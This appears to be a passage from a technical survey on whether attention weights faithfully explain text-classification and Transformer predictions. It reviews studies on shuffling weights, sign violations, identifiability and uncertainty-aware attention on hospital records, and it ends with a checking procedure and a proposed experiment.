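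Tutek and Šnajder explain why shuffling the weights can have so little effect. In these networks, the score before the final logistic function is the weighted average of the scores that each position would give by itself. If three positions have scores of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, any attention weights produce a probability of about 0.95. With scores of 6, 0 and −1, the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.98, but reversing the weights gives 0.48. Ordinary LSTMs are often closer to the first case, because the encoder spreads information about the prediction to nearly every position. In one AG News experiment, single positions gave an average probability of 0.89.

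Adding layers increases the mixing. In Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests, shuffling the weights lowered F1 on IMDb by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Stacking attention layers causes the same problem. Suppose the first layer makes position one an equal mixture of words one and three and leaves the other two positions unchanged, and the second layer then gives the three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Word three contributes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.45 of the final average and word one only 0.35, although position three has the lowest weight. Real Transformers also transform the vectors between layers, so for them this calculation would be only approximate.

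### Training for more faithful weights

Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each encoded vector close to the original vector for its word. One method, called tying, penalises the squared distance between the two vectors. Another method hides some words during training and makes the network predict them from the encoded text, so the encoder has to retain information about individual words. They also tried attaching the original word vector to the encoded one. The table gives F1 with the trained weights, followed by the drop in F1 when they shuffled those weights.

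| Training | SST | AG News | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 / −5.0 | 95.9 / −3.9 | 88.3 / −13.4 |
| Word vector attached | 83.7 / −4.7 | 95.9 / −2.6 | 88.3 / −14.0 |
| Tying | 83.5 / −18.0 | 95.0 / −14.6 | 87.1 / −43.3 |
| Predicting hidden words | 82.8 / −15.6 | 95.2 / −6.6 | 87.5 / −26.5 |

Tying makes predictions depend much more on the weights and lowers F1 by about one point. Attaching the word vector makes little difference on these tasks, perhaps because later layers can ignore it. Adding the word vector to the encoded one gave similar results, even though the sum retained a lot of information about each word. The model must therefore both keep this information and stop the encoder from spreading information about the predicted label to the vectors of neutral words.

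Sensitivity to shuffling is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the weights matter but not that they rank the words correctly. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful row as one that emphasises words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible. They call their methods an improvement, but by no means foolproof.

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) add a score for each word in the vocabulary that doesn't depend on context. The network multiplies each position's contribution by both this score and its attention weight. The table gives the average share of words they had to remove from the text to change the decision, with and without the simplest version of this task scaling. BERT here has an extra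 attention layer on top, and the word rankings use that layer's weights.

| Encoder | Ranked by weight, without / with scaling | Ranked by weight × gradient, without / with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% / 46% | 52% / 29% |
| LSTM | 56% / 48% | 44% / 20% |
| Convolutional | 45% / 47% | 27% / 16% |
| Word by word | 41% / 43% | 17% / 15% |

Scaling helps mainly when the ranking includes gradients. When only the top-ranked word was removed, scaling made plain attention weights a worse guide for every encoder except BERT. With an LSTM, for example, removing the word with the highest weight changed 6.2% of decisions before scaling and 4.8% after. A likely reason is that the scaled network uses the product of the weight and the word's score, and the gradient reflects that score while the attention weight alone does not.

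Scaling might also make decisions easier to overturn. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that it usually reduced the number of words that had to be removed to change a decision, even when the words were ranked in other ways, including ones that don't use attention. Their main comparison is between attention in the scaled network and other methods in the unscaled one, so it doesn't separate the effect of better explanations from that of a more fragile model.

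### Evidence for or against a prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. If a review calls the service "good" but the food "horrible garbage", a network that predicts a negative rating may still give "good" a high weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) test for this problem in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They remove the input with the largest explanation score and measure the change in the model's confidence in its prediction. If the score is positive but confidence rises, for example from 0.80 to 0.88, the explanation has the wrong sign, which they call a violation.

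The table gives the share of violations when they ranked inputs by attention weight, alone or multiplied by all or part of its gradient.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of plain attention weights mainly to the missing sign, but the middle rows suggest that this is about half of the explanation. Multiplying the weights by the sign alone keeps the same input ranked highest and changes only the predicted direction of its effect. Multiplying by the size can rank a different input highest, but the prediction is still that this input supports the decision. Either change lowers the violations considerably, and on AG News the size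 helps more than the sign. Attention weights therefore mislead both because they lack a sign and because the highest weight may be on an input with little effect.

The missing sign also affects how to interpret Serrano and Smith's results. Removing positions in gradient order takes out evidence for a decision first, while removing them in attention order may take out evidence against it, which makes the decision harder to change. Some of the gap between the two orders therefore reflects direction rather than importance. Readers who take a high weight to mean only that the network used a position heavily are not misled about direction, but readers of most coloured heatmaps are likely to infer more than that.

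All nine explanation methods that Liu and colleagues tested produced violations, and the problem generally grew with more layers. The usual tests of faithfulness did not detect it. On some models that answer questions about images, attention weights had a violation rate of about 40% but still scored well on other measures.

### Comparing attention with post-hoc methods

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model from outside, by calculating gradients or by changing the input and observing the output. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared them with attention mathematically, using a classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. In this model, each head's output is

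Σ α_t × (w · v_t),

where α_t is the attention weight of position t, v_t is its value, and w contains the output layer's parameters. The model averages the heads and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

Each position's contribution to the output is its attention weight multiplied by w · v_t, so the weight alone does not determine the contribution. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values of w · v_t are 0.5, −4 and 1. The contributions are then 0.35, −0.8 and 0.1, so the output is −0.35 and the prediction is negative. The second position makes the prediction negative, although the first has more than three times its weight. Averaging the weights over heads loses more information, because a position can raise the output in one head and lower it in another.

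Lopardo and colleagues derive formulas for gradient explanations and for LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. They conclude that these methods can capture more useful information than attention weights alone. In one example review, attention ranks "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods does. LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input also show that "questionable" lowers the prediction.

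This analysis shows that attention weights are incomplete explanations even in a model without an encoder that mixes words or a stack of layers. It provides weaker support for trusting post-hoc methods in general. LIME's shortened texts can be unlike anything in the training data, and Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc methods can be inaccurate and open to manipulation. In their one-layer model, multiplying each attention weight by w · v_t could also correct the explanation. Multiplying by the length of the value vector, which Liu and colleagues tested, isn't enough because a length has no sign.

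### Transformers and large language models

Lopardo and colleagues also review research on how Transformers use attention. Wen and colleagues trained Transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets and found that the attention pattern of a single layer could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. Li and colleagues showed that a Transformer learning topics could come close to the best possible loss with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensated. Cui and colleagues found two solutions to a counting task, one in which attention hardly depended on the words and one in which it depended on their meaning. These tasks are artificial or simplified, but the results are reasons not to infer how a Transformer works from its attention weights alone.

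Some evidence does support using attention as an explanation, mostly for grammar. Clark and colleagues found that attention in BERT can reliably explain tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and Vig and Belinkov found similar results for GPT-2. Bibal and colleagues, who reviewed the debate in 2022, concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and type of input. They expect every method to fail in some cases because an explanation simplifies the model, so a single failure is weak evidence against a method's usefulness.

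A Transformer also has many rows of attention weights to choose from. The six-layer encoder described earlier has 48 heads, so each word has 48 rows. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each row has its highest weight on a random word. The chance that at least one of a word's 48 rows peaks on the word a researcher hoped to find is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Showing the head that best fits the expected explanation therefore provides almost no evidence for it, especially in current language models, which have many more heads.

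Recent work on large language models has mostly used attention weights to predict whether an answer is wrong, rather than to explain it. The methods of Vazhentsev and colleagues and of van Dijk, described earlier, do this. Their success shows that the weights contain information about errors, just as Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test showed that they contain information about labels. But a pattern can accompany an error without causing it, so these methods do not show that heavily weighted words are the reasons for an answer.

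### Checking a model's weights

Before citing a model's attention weights as reasons for its predictions, one can check them with the following steps. Steps 2 and 7 require retraining, which is rarely practical for a large language model, so the other steps matter most for such models.

1. **State the claim in advance.** Say which layer and heads the weights come from, how they are combined, and whether a high weight is supposed to mean that a word mattered or that it supported the prediction. Choose the heads on separate examples from those used in the test.
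2. **Check that the task needs attention.** Train the same network with uniform weights. If it does about as well, its learned weights are a poor basis for an explanation.
3. **Check that the weights affect the output.** Shuffle them in the finished network and record the changes for each class separately, since they may matter for only one. A large change shows that the weights have an effect, but not that they identify the right words.
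4. **Check that positions still stand for words.** Where the output layer allows it, calculate the prediction from each position alone. If neutral words such as "the" give nearly the same prediction as the whole text, the encoder has spread the evidence. Also delete words from the text itself and run the whole model again, because setting a weight to zero leaves the word's influence on other positions intact.
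5. **Compare orders of removal.** Remove words in order of attention weight, at random, by gradient, and by weight multiplied by gradient, all in the same model. Repeat the test with a different way of removing words, such as replacing them with a mask, in case the model reacts to the gap itself.
6. **Check the direction.** Remove the word with the highest weight and count how often confidence in the prediction rises. If this happens often, don't present high weights as support for the prediction.
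7. **Train alternatives.** Train several networks from different starting parameters, and an adversary that copies the predictions with different weights. Compare the adversary's weights with the normal variation between runs. If very different weights give the same predictions, present the attention weights as one possible account.
8. **Report the result by task and type of input.** Give the failure rates along with the explanation. If people also rate the explanations, report their ratings as evidence of plausibility only.

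## Using the uncertainty of a weight in an explanation

An attention map normally shows one weight for each position. A network with random attention weights can also show the standard deviation of each weight over many draws. A doctor would then see that "insulin" had a weight of 0.60 ± 0.02, or of 0.60 ± 0.25. The data often can't determine this standard deviation, even though it looks like a measure of how far to trust the weight.

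### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three positions have values 10, 20 and 15, so the third is the average of the first two. The rows of attention weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an output of 15, and so does any mixture of them. Later layers receive the same number in every case, so the observed label is equally likely under all of these rows, and their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. If the prior allows only these rows and spreads the third weight evenly between 0 and 1, that weight's standard deviation is 0.29 both before and after the label is known. If the prior instead puts the third weight at 0.90 ± 0.02, the reader sees a confident 0.90 even though the label provided no evidence for it.

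Different attention weights can give the same output even when the values are all different. In the running example, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the values 10, 20 and 40 give an output of 15. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) and (5/6, 0, 1/6) give the same output. The second position's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.5 if the other two weights changed to compensate.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition under which a head's attention weights can change without changing its output. If each value vector has d entries, keeping the output fixed puts d constraints on the weights, and making them sum to one adds another. With n positions, the weights can therefore move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax weights are all above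 zero, so a small enough change is normally possible. The possible change gets smaller when a weight that has to fall is already close to zero, and it can vanish when one position has nearly all the weight. The value vectors in BERT's heads have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this proof ignores how a network produces its weights. The scores are products of queries and keys, which have a limited number of entries, so the network may be unable to generate some of the alternative rows. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, though still not always unique. To remedy this, they make the value vectors as long as the token embeddings, which would raise the limit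 from 64 to 512 tokens in the original Transformer. They report no loss of performance on text classification.

Their objection is weaker for random attention. Methods that draw separate noise for each score, including Bayesian attention modules, can produce score tables that queries and keys cannot, so they can sample rows that the deterministic network could not produce.

Another response is to pick one row by rule. Brunner and colleagues define "effective attention" as what remains of a row after subtracting the part that has no effect on the output. For BERT, it matched the ordinary weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, it lacked the peak that ordinary attention has on the marker that separates sentences. But effective attention can be negative and needn't sum to one. In the running example, it is about (0.07, 0.14,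 0.29), which still gives 15 but ranks the positions in the opposite order. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, which is also unique and keeps the weights a probability distribution. Either rule removes the ambiguity by convention, without adding evidence about which positions mattered.

A wide spread in the weights therefore doesn't mean the prediction is uncertain. If half the draws are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and half are (0.83, 0, 0.17), the second weight has a standard deviation of 0.25, but the output is always 15.

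### Uncertain weights on hospital records

The most developed attempt to use the spread in an explanation comes from Heo and colleagues, whose network computes a separate noise level for each attention score. They trained it on three sets of medical records:

- 4,000 intensive-care records from PhysioNet, each covering 48 hours and 36 measurements such as heart rate and temperature, with four prediction tasks including death.
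- 3,699 patients' check-up records over 11 years, for predicting pancreatic cancer.
- 22,395 hospital records from MIMIC, for predicting sepsis.

The underlying network, RETAIN, suits explanation better than most because it averages simple embeddings of the readings, with no encoder to mix them first. Each reading's contribution is its value multiplied by the attention weights and the relevant parameters. These contributions plus a constant equal the score used for the prediction. They can be negative, so they distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

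Heo and colleagues worked with a physician to examine one patient in the mortality task. The patient had just gone onto a ventilator, and their consciousness score had fallen from 15 to 10. The network gave both facts strong weights with little spread. It also attended to a heart rate of 57, slightly below the normal range, and to a urine reading whose previous value was missing, but the weights on these had a wide spread. The deterministic version emphasised blood pressure, which was normal. A useful attention map would look like this, but one patient isn't enough to establish that the spreads are usually so sensible.

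They then asked clinicians to mark the meaningful variables in records from men and women in ten age groups, with about 132 variables per record. Deterministic attention selected 75% of the variables the clinicians marked and left out 68% of the others. The uncertainty-aware network scored 87% and 82%. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It also doesn't test the spread, since it compares which variables each network selected, not how uncertain their weights were.

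Another experiment added Gaussian noise to the mortality data. Heo and colleagues report that their network "captures" 86% of the noisy features and the deterministic one 59%, presumably meaning that the weights on those features fell below the threshold of 0.01. If so, the network learned to give most noisy features little weight, which is valuable, but this is again evidence about the size of the weights rather than their uncertainty.

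The spread does matter when the network is allowed to answer "I don't know". Heo and colleagues ran the network 30 times per patient, with dropout and attention noise, and withheld the prediction if the outputs varied too much. They compared this method with deterministic attention plus dropout, setting each method's threshold so that 70% of all patients received a correct prediction. The sepsis figures for their method come from a version that also models noise in the final output.

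| Task | Method | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Deterministic attention with dropout | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Sepsis | Uncertainty-aware | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Pancreatic cancer | Deterministic attention with dropout | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Pancreatic cancer | Uncertainty-aware | 14.3% | 15.7% |

The reduction in errors on sepsis is large, but Heo and colleagues overstate it when they describe all the withheld predictions as potentially incorrect. At most 16% of these patients had sepsis, so always predicting no sepsis would be correct at least 84% of the time. If the network was at least that accurate overall, about half or more of its withheld predictions would have been correct.

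On the mortality task, the two methods withheld almost the same number of wrong predictions, 29 and 28. But the uncertainty-aware network withheld 22 that would have missed a death, compared with 14 for the baseline, which may be useful in a hospital. However, the rule for withholding uses the spread of the prediction, so its success is not evidence that the spread of any single weight is a good guide to the explanation.

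### Maps of spread in other models

Zhang and colleagues drew two maps for each of two questions from visual question answering, one of the mean attention weights and one of each weight's standard deviation divided by its mean. In the first question, the network was mostly certain about where each word attended. The exception was "ball", whose weights had a wide spread and were highest on average for "Did" and "the". Zhang and colleagues present the maps as an illustration and did not test whether the wide spread means that these odd weights are unreliable.

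The second map may also partly repeat the first, because a belief network tends to give weakly attended words a wide relative spread regardless of the evidence. Any test of the spread must therefore control for the mean.

UAT-LITE assigns uncertainty to words rather than to attention weights. Hossain and colleagues also divide the variance of the prediction among the layers for one question that the passage answers and one that it does not. The two profiles differ by at most 0.2 percentage points at any stage. Yet they label the middle layers "escalating uncertainty" for the unanswerable question and "confidence reinforcement" for the answerable one. These labels must come from knowing the right answer, because nobody could infer them from such small differences. Elsewhere they say they do not treat attention as a faithful explanation.

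### Making attention stable instead

One could also try to remove the instability instead of displaying it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, look for a replacement row of attention weights that meets three conditions:

1. The prediction stays close to the one that the original weights give.
2. The k positions with the highest weights largely overlap with the original top k.
3. Any small change to the new weights has little effect on the prediction.

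Training alternates between searching for the small change that disturbs the prediction most and adjusting the weights to resist it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed an ordinary network's prediction for a review from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. With the new weights, the prediction stayed 98.9% negative and the map barely changed. They report greater stability across random seeds, altered embeddings and altered words, with almost no loss of accuracy, and conclude that the new weights are a more faithful explanation.

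That conclusion is doubtful. Under the second condition, the original ranking is the standard for a good explanation, so if the original weights emphasised the wrong words, the new ones will too. The third condition is easier to meet when the weights have little effect on the prediction. Hu and colleagues say that ideally no change to the weights, however large, would affect the prediction. This would be true if all the values were equal, say 15, 15 and 15, but then the weights would explain nothing. Their method replaces only the attention row, which limits how close it can get to this case. Still, Jain and Wallace counted the same insensitivity as evidence against attention.

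### How to interpret a wide or narrow spread

Showing the spread of attention weights is most useful when it stops a reader from relying on small differences. Suppose two words have mean weights of 0.40 and 0.35, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they vary independently, the second word has the higher weight in about 36% of draws. An ordinary attention map would rank the first word higher without showing that the order is uncertain. A wide spread is therefore a good reason not to present one map as the only explanation for a prediction.

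This holds only if the network predicts by averaging sampled passes. If it uses a mean pass instead, the spread describes attention rows that were not used to compute the prediction.

A narrow spread is less informative, because it may result from setting k to 1,000 or from a narrow prior. It also describes a single trained network, and networks trained from different random seeds can attend to different words. One network might give a word a weight of 0.70 ± 0.03 and another 0.30 ± 0.03, and a reader who saw only one of these results could not tell from the spread that the other differs.

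The spread of a weight describes uncertainty about its size, but the dispute over explanation is mostly about what a large weight means. Even an exactly known weight can be an unfaithful explanation. If three positions all have the value 15, the first may have a weight of exactly 0.7, but removing it leaves the output at 15. In a deeper network, the position may also represent a mixture of words.

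Jain and Wallace suggested that their search for alternative weights could also measure how reliable an explanation is. The search addresses non-uniqueness more directly and does not need random attention. In the running example, it would show that the second weight could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and this range would not depend on a prior.

### An experiment to test the spread

If the spread of a weight is useful in an explanation, weights with a low spread should predict the effect of removing an input better than equally large weights with a high spread. A limited search found no study that had tested this, although two recent papers include part of such a test.

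*Contribution Weights* (2026) removes tokens from language models' inputs to compare ways of ranking them. Its own measure, which also uses the lengths and directions of vectors, predicted the damage better than raw attention weights for every model, dataset and removal rate, but it does not consider uncertainty. *CVTA* (2026), on forecasting irregular time series, sets the three highest or three lowest attention weights to zero and rescales the rest. Removing the highest greatly increased the error and removing the lowest had almost no effect, so the paper concludes that its weights are faithful. Much of this result follows from the test's design, because deleting a tiny weight barely changes an average. The paper gives confidence intervals for the average change in error, but not for the weights.

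The full experiment needs a network in which the spread of each attention weight depends on the input, such as Heo and colleagues' model or a belief network. For each word in a set of held-out texts, one would record the mean and standard deviation of its weight over 400 draws. One would then delete the word, run the network again with the same random noise for the remaining words, and record the size of the change in the average prediction. With 400 draws, a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a standard error of only 0.005 in the mean, so if weights with a wide spread predicted these changes poorly, imprecise means would not explain it.

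The comparison should use words with nearly equal mean weights. Suppose that, among words with a mean weight of about 0.3, deleting each of three whose weights have a low spread changes the predicted probability by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, while deleting each of three whose weights have a high spread changes it by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.19. The average change is 0.10 in both groups, but using that average as the forecast for each word gives a mean absolute error of 0.013 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. A consistent gap across several tasks and training runs would justify showing readers the spread.

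The groups should also match in word type and frequency, because spreads might be wide mainly for punctuation or rare words. The spread should do better than signals that take less computation, such as the variation that ordinary dropout produces. One should also repeat the test by setting the weight to zero instead of deleting the word. Chrysostomou and Aletras delete the word itself because they treat an importance score as a claim about the word. If a low spread helps only when the weight is set to zero, the result is evidence about the attention layer but not about the text.

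Comparing short and long texts provides a further check. In a network with BERT's head size, a head's output normally determines its attention weights on texts of up to 64 tokens, but on longer texts different weights can produce the same output. If the spread is informative on short texts but not on long ones, this non-uniqueness is a likely reason.
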